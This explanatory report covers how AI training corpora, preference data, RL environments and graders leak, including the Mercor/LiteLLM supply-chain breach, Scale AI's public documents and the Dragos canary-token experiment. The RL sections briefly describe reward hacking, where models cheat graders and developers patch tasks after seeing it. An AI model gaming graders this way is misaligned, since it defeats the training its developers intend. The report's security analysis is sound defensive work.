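# Protecting AI training data, preference data and reinforcement-learning environments

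## What are training corpora, preference data and reinforcement-learning environments?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. AI developers guard these weights, which are produced using other files: the text on which training begins, example answers for the model to imitate, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and simulated settings in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. Anyone with access to these files can copy them, and many of them are handled by more people than the weights are.

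Developers train models in a fairly standard order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly released family of models, describes pretraining on a very large body of text, "midtraining" on a smaller and more selective one, fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and finally reinforcement learning. The details vary by developer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection used human preferences in the reinforcement-learning stage of training its model Beam, rather than in a separate stage.

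### The pretraining corpus and its recipe

During pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. For Beam, Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, and other suppliers of crawled pages. Software extracted the text, removed exact copies and gave quality scores to each of the remaining 97 billion documents. The engineers then sorted the documents by subject, removed near-duplicates and filtered the rest, first with simple rules and then, for most subjects, with small classifiers trained to recognise good text. They added source code and text transcribed from PDF files. The finished pretraining corpus held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens.

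In the last step before training, Reflection compiled the whole mixture into sequences of about 16,000 tokens each, in the exact order of training, and labelled every stretch of text by source document. A developer working this way holds the same material in at least three forms, as raw pages, as cleaned and scored documents, and as packed sequences. Another developer could most easily reuse the scored documents, re-sorting them for its own model. Anyone who has the packed sequences and their labels can also count how much of each source the owner used.

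Those proportions are part of the data recipe, meaning the filters, source proportions and ordering that turn raw material into a training corpus. Beam's recipe included the cut-off scores for each classifier and a split of roughly 35% English web text, 35% code, 24% science and technical material and 5% web text in other languages. It also included a schedule that repeated the best English web pages up to about twice and dropped the lower-scoring tiers. The corpus fills a storage system, but most of a recipe fits in a few configuration files, and an engineer could remember much of it.

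### Demonstrations and preference records

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do as a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on pairs of a prompt and a response, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. A pair is an expert demonstration when a specialist wrote the response for the model to imitate. The training file is a long list of prompt-response pairs, and for a model that uses tools, each response also includes the commands issued and the output returned. Many pairs have no human author. Reflection generated most of its coding and reasoning examples with an earlier version of its own model and kept the correct ones. It also used some handwritten examples for narrower purposes, such as teaching Beam to identify itself.

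Many qualities of a good answer are easier to recognise than to write down, so developers also collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a person (or another model) judged better. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, an openly licensed dataset with 40,476 preference records, prints this one in full:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Domain and language | Code; JavaScript, HTML and CSS |
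| Context | A request for a program that scrambles a typed sentence: reverse the words, reverse the letters in each word, then insert each word's first letter between its letters |
| Response 1 | A program that attempts all three steps and checks the length limit in the request |
| Response 2 | A program that does the two reversals but never inserts the extra letters, followed by a long explanation |
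| Individual preferences | −1, −3 and −2, each with a sentence or two of reasons |
| Overall preference | −2, "Response 1 is better than Response 2" |

The scale runs from −3 to 3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that three to five people judged each pair independently, and that the overall score is the rounded average of the three judgements that agreed most closely.

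Training uses only part of the record. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, the script that loads and prepares these records, uses only the sign of the overall score. For the record above, it would output the prompt, label Response 1 "chosen" and Response 2 "rejected", and discard the strength of the preference and all three explanations. One method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on such pairs. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then uses its scores to train the main model. With either method, the company that collected the judgements may hold more detailed data than the training run uses.

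The instructions to annotators are a separate document. In their published instructions, Wang and colleagues tell annotators which prompts to skip and how to rate an answer on five scales. When two answers differ, annotators should give priority to overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and if the answers seem tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. A rival who read only this document would have none of the 40,476 records, but would know how the developer wanted its model to behave and could hire annotators to apply the same standard.

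### Environments, tasks and graders

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes the common version, in which the model makes between a few and hundreds of attempts at one problem, and each attempt, or "rollout", receives its own score. The model learns from the differences between attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem if they all succeed or all fail.

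Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, distinguish RL environments from tasks. An environment consists of the actions open to the model and everything that determines their effects, such as files, programs and the state of a simulated application. A task is a prompt that sets a goal in that environment, together with a grader. The industry uses these terms more loosely, partly because environments and tasks are often sold together. An imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

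The bug-fixing task is the easiest to examine in full. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which describes an automated method for turning public code into tasks, includes a record for a small Python project named typedflow.

| Part of the task | In this case | Shown to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and commit | The typedflow code, at one fixed version | Yes |
| Problem statement | A report that the new syntax "doesn't work" and handles its arguments wrongly | Yes |
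| Installation commands | Steps that install a compiler and the project itself | Run in advance |
| Reference patch | The project's own repair, including a change to the file `nodes/base.py` | No |
| Test patch | Changes to the test file `test_flow.py` | No |
| Fail-to-pass list | Names of tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it | No |

The record does not fix the tools; the environment around it does. In the software-engineering environments of *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on another openly described model, the model can run commands in Bash (a text-based way to control a computer) and edit files, for at most 200 turns. An attempt at the typedflow bug in such a setting would go roughly like this. The system starts an isolated copy of the project and passes the model the bug report. The model lists the files, opens a few, runs something to reproduce the fault, edits the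 code, and sees the output of each command before choosing the next. When it submits, the system runs the tests. *SWE-World* (2026) writes the scoring rule for this kind of task compactly: for a submitted patch *P* and a set of required tests *U*,

*r* = 1 if and only if every test in *U* passes under *P*.

A patch that repairs most of the fault therefore earns no more than one that repairs nothing.

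The model must not have access to a task's hidden parts, or training would encourage reward hacking, which is earning a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. Reflection graded each submitted patch in a separate environment and removed later versions of the code from the project's history, where the model might have found the answer. A finished task therefore includes the bug, the tests and any fixes its makers added after seeing models cheat.

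Some graders use a judging model instead of a test suite. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one for professional work such as reports and spreadsheets. The model checks the finished documents against a weighted list of criteria and gives a score of 1 or 0 depending on whether the total clears a threshold. The list of criteria, the model's instructions and the threshold are all part of the grader.

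A task can be stored as a small folder. The widely used format in Harbor's *Overview* has an instruction file, a settings file, and directories for the environment, the reference solution and the tests. According to Harbor, the test script must end by writing a numerical reward to a file. Developers collect such folders in large numbers. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) released 32,079 tasks built from bug reports in 3,617 code repositories, and Reflection started with several million tasks of all kinds before cutting the pool to nearly one million.

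Training then produces another asset, logs of the model's attempts. Beam's main run generated over 100 million of these attempts, or rollouts. The log of a successful attempt is a step-by-step worked solution, and Barber and Denain report that labs reuse such attempts as examples for supervised training. Someone who has only the logs can train a model to imitate the successes without running the environment. Failed attempts and detected cheats are also useful because they show where a model is weak and which graders it has learned to fool.

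Data, recipe, annotator instructions and logs can be separated in practice as well as in theory. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the Olmo series, lists the weights, training data, code and recipes, training logs and intermediate checkpoints as distinct releases. The Olmo team released all of them, but a thief could take one without getting the rest.

### Who holds copies

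The finished corpus and its recipe usually stay with the developer and the cloud companies that store and process them. Reflection built its data pipeline to run on most cloud providers' machines, which saves effort but increases the number of places where the files may be stored. Suppliers of crawled web pages keep the raw pages they sold, but they don't need to see the filtered result.

More people handle preference data. Two data vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions for the collection that Wang and colleagues describe. Each annotator needed to see only a small fraction of the records, but all of them had to read the guidelines to follow them.

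Environments have the most varied holders. Barber and Denain list specialised startups, older data vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, the developers' own teams, and software companies that may help to build environments around their own products. A vendor may sell the same task to several labs, so that each has a copy as well as the vendor, or charge one lab a premium for exclusivity. Contractors who write tasks have at least their own work. Every attempt at a task needs a running copy of the environment, so the files also spread across the machines that host the training. Beam's system ran 110,000 attempts at once.

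Logs and recipes should have the fewest holders, but some information about them still gets out. Reflection told its vendors about flaws it had found in their tasks, which is sensible quality control but also reveals to outsiders something about how the training is going.

### What a thief gains and an owner loses

Security specialists try to protect three properties of a file. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and systems can read it. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means that authorized users can access it when they need it. If someone copies a set of hidden tests without permission, the tests lose their confidentiality but keep their integrity and availability, so the owner's training continues as before and the owner may not notice the copying.

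How much that copy is worth to the person who took it can be set out as a sum with a ceiling:

*thief's gain = replacement cost saved + value of time saved + what the thief learns of the owner's plans, limited by the thief's own compute and skill.*

Replacement cost is the least the thief would have had to pay to get something equally useful another way, which may be very different from what the owner paid. For the JavaScript record above it is zero, because NVIDIA lets anyone download the dataset. It could be large for a private imitation of a company's accounting system, with hundreds of tasks that people have checked against cheating. Time is a separate term because money does not always buy speed. The builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed found it harder to manage task writers and check their work than to find experts. The third term covers what the thief can infer about the owner's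 strategy. A thief who finds many tasks about insurance paperwork could guess what the owner's next model is for, and some developers build environments in-house partly to keep such priorities private.

A thief's computing power limits what they can do with stolen environments. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for just under four weeks, and its main reinforcement-learning run used about 10,500 for four weeks, or some 42,000 processor-weeks. A thief with a few hundred processors who had every task in Beam's pool could still only train a much smaller model, or train for much less time. The thief also needs the skill to use the environments. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards supervised fine-tuning because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to build. Stolen logs of successful attempts may be more useful to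 such a lab than the environments that produced them. The tasks must also suit the thief's model. Reflection chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for Beam, and a weaker model might fail nearly all of them and learn very little.

Stolen weights already contain the result of every training stage, so a thief with suitable hardware and software to run the model can use its abilities on the day of the theft. A thief who steals data must first get the training software to work and train a model, which takes processor-weeks and may produce something worse than the original. But the data can be used for more than one model. The thief can add the same tasks to their own material when training their next model, and perhaps the one after that, until models solve the tasks too easily to learn from them.

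The owner's loss has to be assessed separately from the thief's gain. Copying leaves the owner's data in place, but the owner can lose a lead over a rival, the exclusivity it paid for, or the trust of people whose material it held. If a poorly equipped group steals a million tasks and cannot train on them, it gains almost nothing, and the owner loses almost nothing until the group passes them to someone who can. A rival that already has plenty of conversations might also learn almost nothing from stolen logs of real customers' conversations, but the owner would still have to answer to every customer whose words got out.

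## How have these assets leaked so far?

Most public evidence of leaked training material involves companies that work for AI developers, such as data vendors and hosts that run models for others. The best-known case is the breach of Mercor in spring 2026. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

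### The breach of Mercor

The leak began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. Its automated build system, which tests and publishes each new version, ran a security scanner called Trivy that attackers had already tampered with. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame three weaknesses in the build system, which their company has since been rebuilding. First, the system did not hold Trivy to a fixed, checked version, so it ran the tampered one. Second, all the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Third, those secrets included long-lived keys for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

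The attackers used the keys to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site programmers install Python packages from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other computers and similar secrets. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded the infected part of the library. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The malicious code was not in LiteLLM's published source code, so a customer who reviewed that source would have found nothing wrong.

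The maintainers put the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. The Next Web gives 27 March and says the first lawsuit over the breach gives the same date, but the maintainers' record is closer to the event and matches the security researchers' timelines. It is less certain how long the packages stayed available. The maintainers estimate about 40 minutes, until roughly 11:20, but the security company Integrity360 dates the packages' discovery to 11:48 and PyPI's quarantine to 13:38, three hours after the first upload. FutureSearch, the research company that discovered them, added the second infected version to its running notice, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), only at 12:30. LiteLLM asks anyone who installed the library before 16:00 that day to check their systems, which allows for the longer period.

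Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed a breach (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The company said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack and that outside investigators were at work. Security firms attribute the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP, but a different group, the extortion gang Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's files.

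The published accounts don't establish how the malware led to the theft of Mercor's data. The obvious guess is that it picked up a credential at Mercor that someone then used to copy the data, but the accounts identify neither the credential nor the system it opened. Nolan found it unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the files. Researchers at the security firm Wiz think Lapsus$ and TeamPCP were cooperating, while GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* casts some doubt on the Lapsus$ name and describes TeamPCP as the likelier culprit.

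The main claims about the breach have very different support:

| Claim | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of LiteLLM stole credentials | LiteLLM's maintainers and FutureSearch | Confirmed |
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| The thieves have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data | Lapsus$ | Claimed, with samples; Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about it |
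| The breach put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft | A class-action complaint of 1 April | Alleged in court |
| The haul includes customers' datasets | Unconfirmed reports online | Not established |
| The haul includes customers' labelling instructions and data selection criteria | Press reports, as a possibility | Not established |

The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, divides the stolen data into 939 gigabytes of source code for Mercor's platform, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. Those figures already add up to slightly more than four terabytes, which leaves no room for a large dataset belonging to the AI developers who are Mercor's customers.

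That is only mildly reassuring, because the most revealing documents are tiny. Fifty pages of plain-text labelling instructions take up a fraction of a megabyte, too little to notice in a total of this size, and could easily be in a database or a message archive. The samples that Lapsus$ posted appeared to include internal support tickets and messages from the workplace chat service Slack. A vendor's staff would naturally discuss customers' projects in both. Some commentators have gone further than the evidence. The security company Halborn (2026), for example, writes of "the leak of OpenAI, Meta, and Anthropic data" as if it were confirmed.

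Mercor's customers reacted differently to the breach. WIRED reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. Other outlets repeated the report, including TechRepublic in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), but Meta made no public statement. OpenAI continued its projects. According to Benzinga, an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the breach did not affect OpenAI's user data and that the company was investigating whether the breach had exposed proprietary datasets. GRC Report reported that Anthropic was also reviewing its exposure, though Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web published its article on 4 April.

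Meta's pause could mean that a lot was at stake, or that Meta didn't yet know what the thieves had taken and wanted to stop sending new material until it found out. The Next Web argues for the first explanation, on the grounds that a company stops work with an important vendor only when the risk to its methods outweighs the disruption, but the second explains the pause equally well.

By late 2026, neither Mercor nor its customers had publicly confirmed that datasets or labelling instructions were among the stolen files, and no published investigation had ruled it out. Mercor's business seems to have recovered quickly. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that the company was telling investors it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025, and that it had at least one offer at that price. The talks were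 at an early stage. Dina names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and the article's headline describes Meta as lost to the breach. This recovery is weak evidence about what the thieves took, because demand for training data could have grown fast enough to outweigh even a serious leak.

### Instructions on public links

Labelling instructions leaked from another vendor, Scale AI, one of the companies that managed annotators for NVIDIA's preference dataset. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 of these documents and found manuals that Google had marked confidential, about improving the chatbot it then called Bard, and a list of about 700 conversation prompts for an xAI project. Other files gave contractors' names and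 private email addresses alongside judgements of their work. Outsiders could also edit some of the documents, so a stranger could have changed the standard that annotators were applying. Scale AI said it would investigate, and it switched off public sharing from the systems it managed.

Surge AI, a competitor of Scale AI, made a similar mistake. In July 2025 Business Insider found a spreadsheet, open to anyone with the link, that listed the websites Surge's workers could and could not use on a project for Anthropic. Anthropic said it had not known about the document, and Surge took it offline.

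Both exposures probably happened because public links are convenient. A vendor may have to brief thousands of freelancers who have no company account and may leave after a week, and a public link spares it from managing access for each of them. But the owner then can't reconstruct who read the file, because Google Docs does not identify visitors who open a public link without signing in. The Scale AI case therefore shows that a rival could have read confidential instructions, but not that any rival did. At Mercor, someone evidently took files, but it remains unclear whether the files contained anything a rival developer would want.

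### What happened to two million baited prompts

Developers and vendors also send sensitive text to companies that run models for them. For example, if an outside company hosts the model a grader uses to judge attempts, that company receives the scoring criteria with every attempt. When a developer uses hosted models to write training examples or clean up documents, the host receives that text too.

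In 2026 the security company Dragos tested how well such hosts protect what they receive. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that its researchers put canary tokens, which alert their owner when someone uses them, into two million prompts. They found three breached providers, theft of prompts, and hosts that ignored privacy settings. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained its own web links and working login credentials, some of which were keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Nobody had a legitimate reason to log in to those accounts, and because every key was unique, the researchers could trace any login to the prompt that had contained the key.

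Attackers had been inside three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials, and attempted to create user accounts for themselves. On 1 November they added an AI-driven tool for probing computer systems. The stolen keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Dragos is almost certain that the attackers also copied requests from real customers, since the hosts processed these alongside the bait requests from Dragos.

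Resellers have also read prompts without breaking in. Some marketplaces pass each request to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and a reseller that turns on logging can keep everything its customers send. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter (2026)*, an account by the news site anoni.net, the resellers that Dragos traced were apparently individuals on home internet connections, who tried the planted logins one at a time, by hand or close to it.

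A zero-data-retention setting, which is supposed to stop a host from routinely storing prompts and answers after processing a request, did not reliably protect them. Attackers took some requests that carried the setting. Computers at one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those for which the researchers had requested no data collection or no retention.

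A visit to a link is much weaker evidence than a login with a stolen key. The Chinese developer MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. It said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. It switched the mechanism off on the routes where it had confirmed the problem. Dragos also recorded large US providers returning to links after a request. Such automatic scanning breaks a promise not to keep data, but it does not show that anyone read the prompts or trained a model on them.

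After the results, OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to many hosts, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model), in some cases as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and did not name the providers it had dropped. It linked to notices from three hosts, Together, Phala and Novita, and said that not every affected provider had published one. Together's notice concerns prompts that leaked in June and July, so its customers went months without a public explanation.

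Dragos's method is suited to detecting thieves who want passwords. Someone stealing prompts to train a model would ignore an AWS key, and a careful thief would also avoid the links. The three breaches are therefore a minimum, and the experiment cannot measure how much hosted text ends up in a rival's training data.

### The routes out

These cases, together with what developers have said about who holds copies, suggest five main ways for training material to escape.

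| Route | Material most exposed | Public case |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data vendor | Tasks, graders, preference data and instructions from several developers | Mercor, 2026 |
| Contractors | Instructions, plus each worker's own tasks or judgements | Scale AI's public documents, 2025 |
| Departing staff | Recipes, plans and anything small enough to remember | Scale AI's allegations against a former employee, 2025 |
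| Software dependency | Credentials, then whatever they unlock | LiteLLM, 2026 |
| Service provider | Prompts, answers and scoring criteria | The hosts in the Dragos experiment, 2026 |

A leak often involves more than one of these routes. Attackers got into Mercor, a vendor shared by several clients, through a weakness in a software dependency. At Scale AI, also a vendor, contractors played a part in the leak because the company had to get instructions to so many of them.

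A breach at a shared vendor can hurt several competitors at once because the vendor works for all of them with the same staff, the same internal tools and often the same storage, so one sufficiently powerful credential may open every customer's projects. Each customer sees only its own part of what the vendor holds and may judge the vendor's security by the value of that part, even though a thief could gain access to all of it. Lapsus$ reportedly offered Mercor's files at auction, and if they included several developers' material, a single buyer could have compared how those developers train their models. A developer whose secrets were stolen might also be offered its rivals' secrets. Theft of a non-exclusive task from one holder also ends the secrecy of every other holder's copy.

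Using more vendors reduces the risk to some assets and increases it for others. Suppose a developer has four vendors, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the developer has divided its tasks evenly, each breach exposes only a quarter of them, so the expected loss of tasks is the same as with one vendor and a total loss is far less likely. But all four vendors need the full annotator instructions to apply the same standard, so using four vendors instead of one nearly quadruples the chance that the full instructions leak.

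In practice the chances are not independent either, because an attack on one popular library can reach several of a developer's vendors at the same time, or the developer itself. The Next Web cites estimates that LiteLLM was present in 36% of cloud environments, and a company could have installed it without choosing to, because another package required it. Users of LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made copy of the software with its dependencies included) escaped the attack because that image used fixed versions of everything.

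Contractors and departing staff pose a different problem because they have legitimate access. An annotator at home can photograph on-screen instructions without touching the vendor's systems, and file monitoring can't detect a data recipe that an engineer remembers and takes to a new job. Documented cases tend to involve someone who also copied documents. In September 2025, for instance, Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee whom it accused of taking more than 100 confidential documents about its customers.

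### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Each of these leaks became public because the thieves, outsiders or a flaw in the malware exposed it. Lapsus$ advertised what it had stolen because an extortion gang gets paid only if the victim knows about the theft. Journalists could find Scale AI's documents because the links were open. The three breached hosts learned of the intrusions from researchers who had set out to catch the intruders. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because, according to Integrity360, a flaw made it launch copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose staff then looked for the cause. Without that flaw, it might have kept collecting credentials for much longer.

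A rival developer or an intelligence service that wanted training data would want to avoid this kind of attention. It would copy the files quietly and use them to train a model whose outputs might never reveal where the data came from. Breach-reporting laws also mostly cover personal data, so a company that loses only a data recipe or a set of graders can often keep quiet about it. The known cases therefore probably overstate the share of leaks that come from vendors and extortion gangs, and understate the share that come from insiders, quiet intruders and thefts from developers' own systems.

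Some leaks probably never become public, and the reported size of those that do may well be too high. Thieves who want a ransom gain by exaggerating what they hold, and security companies that report on breaches usually have protection to sell.

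## What would a rival gain from a stolen pretraining corpus?

No public evidence shows that any of these leaks included a finished pretraining corpus. The best evidence of what one is worth comes from experiments that train the same model on different data, which have found that better data can save more than half the compute in a training run. A thief saves only the cost of obtaining a comparable corpus, though, and anyone can now download very good ones for free.

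### What curation involves

Curation is the work of turning raw web pages into a training corpus. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts the documents left after each step in building a corpus at Meituan, a Chinese technology company. The team began with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of Common Crawl. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites left 39.1 billion. Simple rules on features such as length and the share of symbols cut this to 34.2 billion, and a small model that scored the writing cut it to 23.2 billion. The team then removed near-duplicates and sampled 2 trillion tokens from the rest, favouring the best documents. The usual thresholds for the simple rules would have kept only 12.7 billion documents and thrown out many technical pages full of formulas.

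Choices like these are hard to get right without testing. Even the software that extracts text from web pages affects how well a model performs. Common Crawl supplies a text version of every page, but *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) got better results by extracting the text again with different software. This raised the score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters (individual weights) from 20.7 to as much as 24.5 on a set of 22 tests, where 0 is the score for guessing and 100 is perfect.

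Removing duplicates can make a corpus worse. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, first removed near-duplicates across 96 Common Crawl snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the model. In one snapshot from 2013, the remaining tenth of the text was worse than the nine-tenths they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave a better model.

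The results of quality filtering depend heavily on the examples of good text the developer uses to train the classifier. In DataComp-LM, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they came from chatbot-style answers and a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Human ratings of quality helped little in choosing documents.

A rival would also learn the proportions in which the sources were mixed. To choose these for Dolma 3, the corpus behind *Olmo 3*, the team trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture. They fitted a formula that predicted test results from the proportions, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted result while limiting how often any source could repeat. Within each web topic, they also repeated the best pages up to seven times and discarded the worst. Good proportions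 are hard to choose by intuition. When the DataComp-LM team added Wikipedia, books and other respectable sources to its best web corpus, the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same addition helped weaker corpora. *SampleMix* (2025) reports that better mixing alone reached comparable accuracy in 1.9 times fewer training steps.

Many developers now also have a language model rewrite part of the corpus. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA used a 12-billion-parameter model to turn noisy pages into clean encyclopedia-style prose, and good pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. This synthetic text makes up 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in the open corpus NVIDIA released. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests why rewriting helps. In earlier experiments from the same series, a model could train on a fact 100 times in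 identical words and still fail to answer a question about it. The model could use the fact once the training text worded it in varied ways.

### Experiments that changed only the data

A fair test of data changes only the training text. The model's size and design and the number of tokens stay the same. Many of these experiments report scores on MMLU, a large set of exam-style multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The table below also includes two newer corpora. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rewritten corpus from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) presents Darwin-CC, for which an AI system designed the cleaning strategy. DCLM is the corpus from the DataComp-LM project.

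| Corpora compared | Model size and training tokens | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb; FineWeb-Edu (2024) | 1.7 billion; 350 billion | MMLU 33%; 37% |
| FineWeb-Edu; DCLM (2024) | 7 billion; 280 billion | MMLU 37.3%; 50.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu; DCLM; the best part of Nemotron-CC (2024) | 8 billion; 1 trillion | MMLU 42.9%; 53.4%; 59.0% |
| Nemotron-CC's synthetic text; BeyondWeb (2025) | 8 billion; 180 billion | Average of 14 tests 61.1%; 63.7% |
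| DCLM; Darwin-CC (2026) | 3 billion; 500 billion | Average of 18 tests 42.4; 44.1 |
| Strong open corpora; CuraWeb (2026) | 3 billion; 1 trillion | Average gain of 1.8% |

In the third row, Su and colleagues changed only the web text, which was 73% of the training mixture, and MMLU scores still varied by 16 points. The average score across ten tests varied by 7 points. *Physics of Language Models* notes that this difference is larger than the gain in the same average from its own improvement to the model's design.

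The gains from 2026 are much smaller than those from 2024. The tests and model sizes differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that picking better pages out of Common Crawl has started to yield smaller improvements.

The scores also overstate the value of text that resembles an exam. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues kept the pages that a classifier rated as educational, aiming at school-level knowledge. FineWeb-Edu had less text on business, entertainment and travel than FineWeb, and a model trained on FineWeb was generally better at predicting ordinary web pages. A rival that wants a model for tasks unlike exams might gain less than the table implies.

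### Turning better data into compute

The BeyondWeb result is the easiest to convert. DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model needed 66.2 billion tokens to match the score that the same model reached after 180 billion tokens with Nemotron-CC's synthetic text. A standard approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, so:

baseline: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (180 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.6 × 10²¹ operations

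BeyondWeb: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (66.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ operations

The saving is about 5.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 63%. In the DataComp-LM project, 5.7 × 10²¹ operations took 3,700 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, the saving is about 3,500 H100-hours, worth about $7,000 at the $2 an hour that the Olmo team assumes.

A saving of $7,000 is too small to motivate a theft, but the same percentage saving would be worth more on a larger run. The main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, which comes to about 977,000 H100-hours, or just under $2 million. Cutting this phase by 63% would save $1.2 million and about four weeks.

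That estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the percentage holds for a model four times as large and a run thirty times as long. It also leaves out the cost of producing the better corpus, which only a thief can ignore. The result comes from DatologyAI, which sells the product, and 60% of the baseline's training mixture was RedPajama, an older, lightly curated web corpus. A rival who used the best open text throughout might gain less. DatologyAI also reports a 7.7-fold speedup over RedPajama alone, but no competent rival would start from RedPajama now, so that figure is of little use for estimating what a thief would gain.

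### How much algorithmic progress is data progress?

Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. People usually call this algorithmic progress, a name that suggests it comes from better model designs.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the gains usually credited to algorithms. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, performs vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having almost the same architecture, and credits the difference to larger datasets that fit the intended tasks more closely. The essay relies on Millidge's experience in the field and offers no measurements.

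*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared models trained with different combinations of public designs and corpora, using one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better corpora cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but the reported gain from both changes together was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The new designs therefore seem to have added little once the new data was in place, at least in models this small.

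The main opposing estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). It attributes 72% of the measured gain in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which almost all language models now use. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more as training runs grow. The paper estimates that these two changes and some smaller innovations together produced a 6,930-fold gain. An earlier study estimated the total at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 3.2 for better data and everything else.

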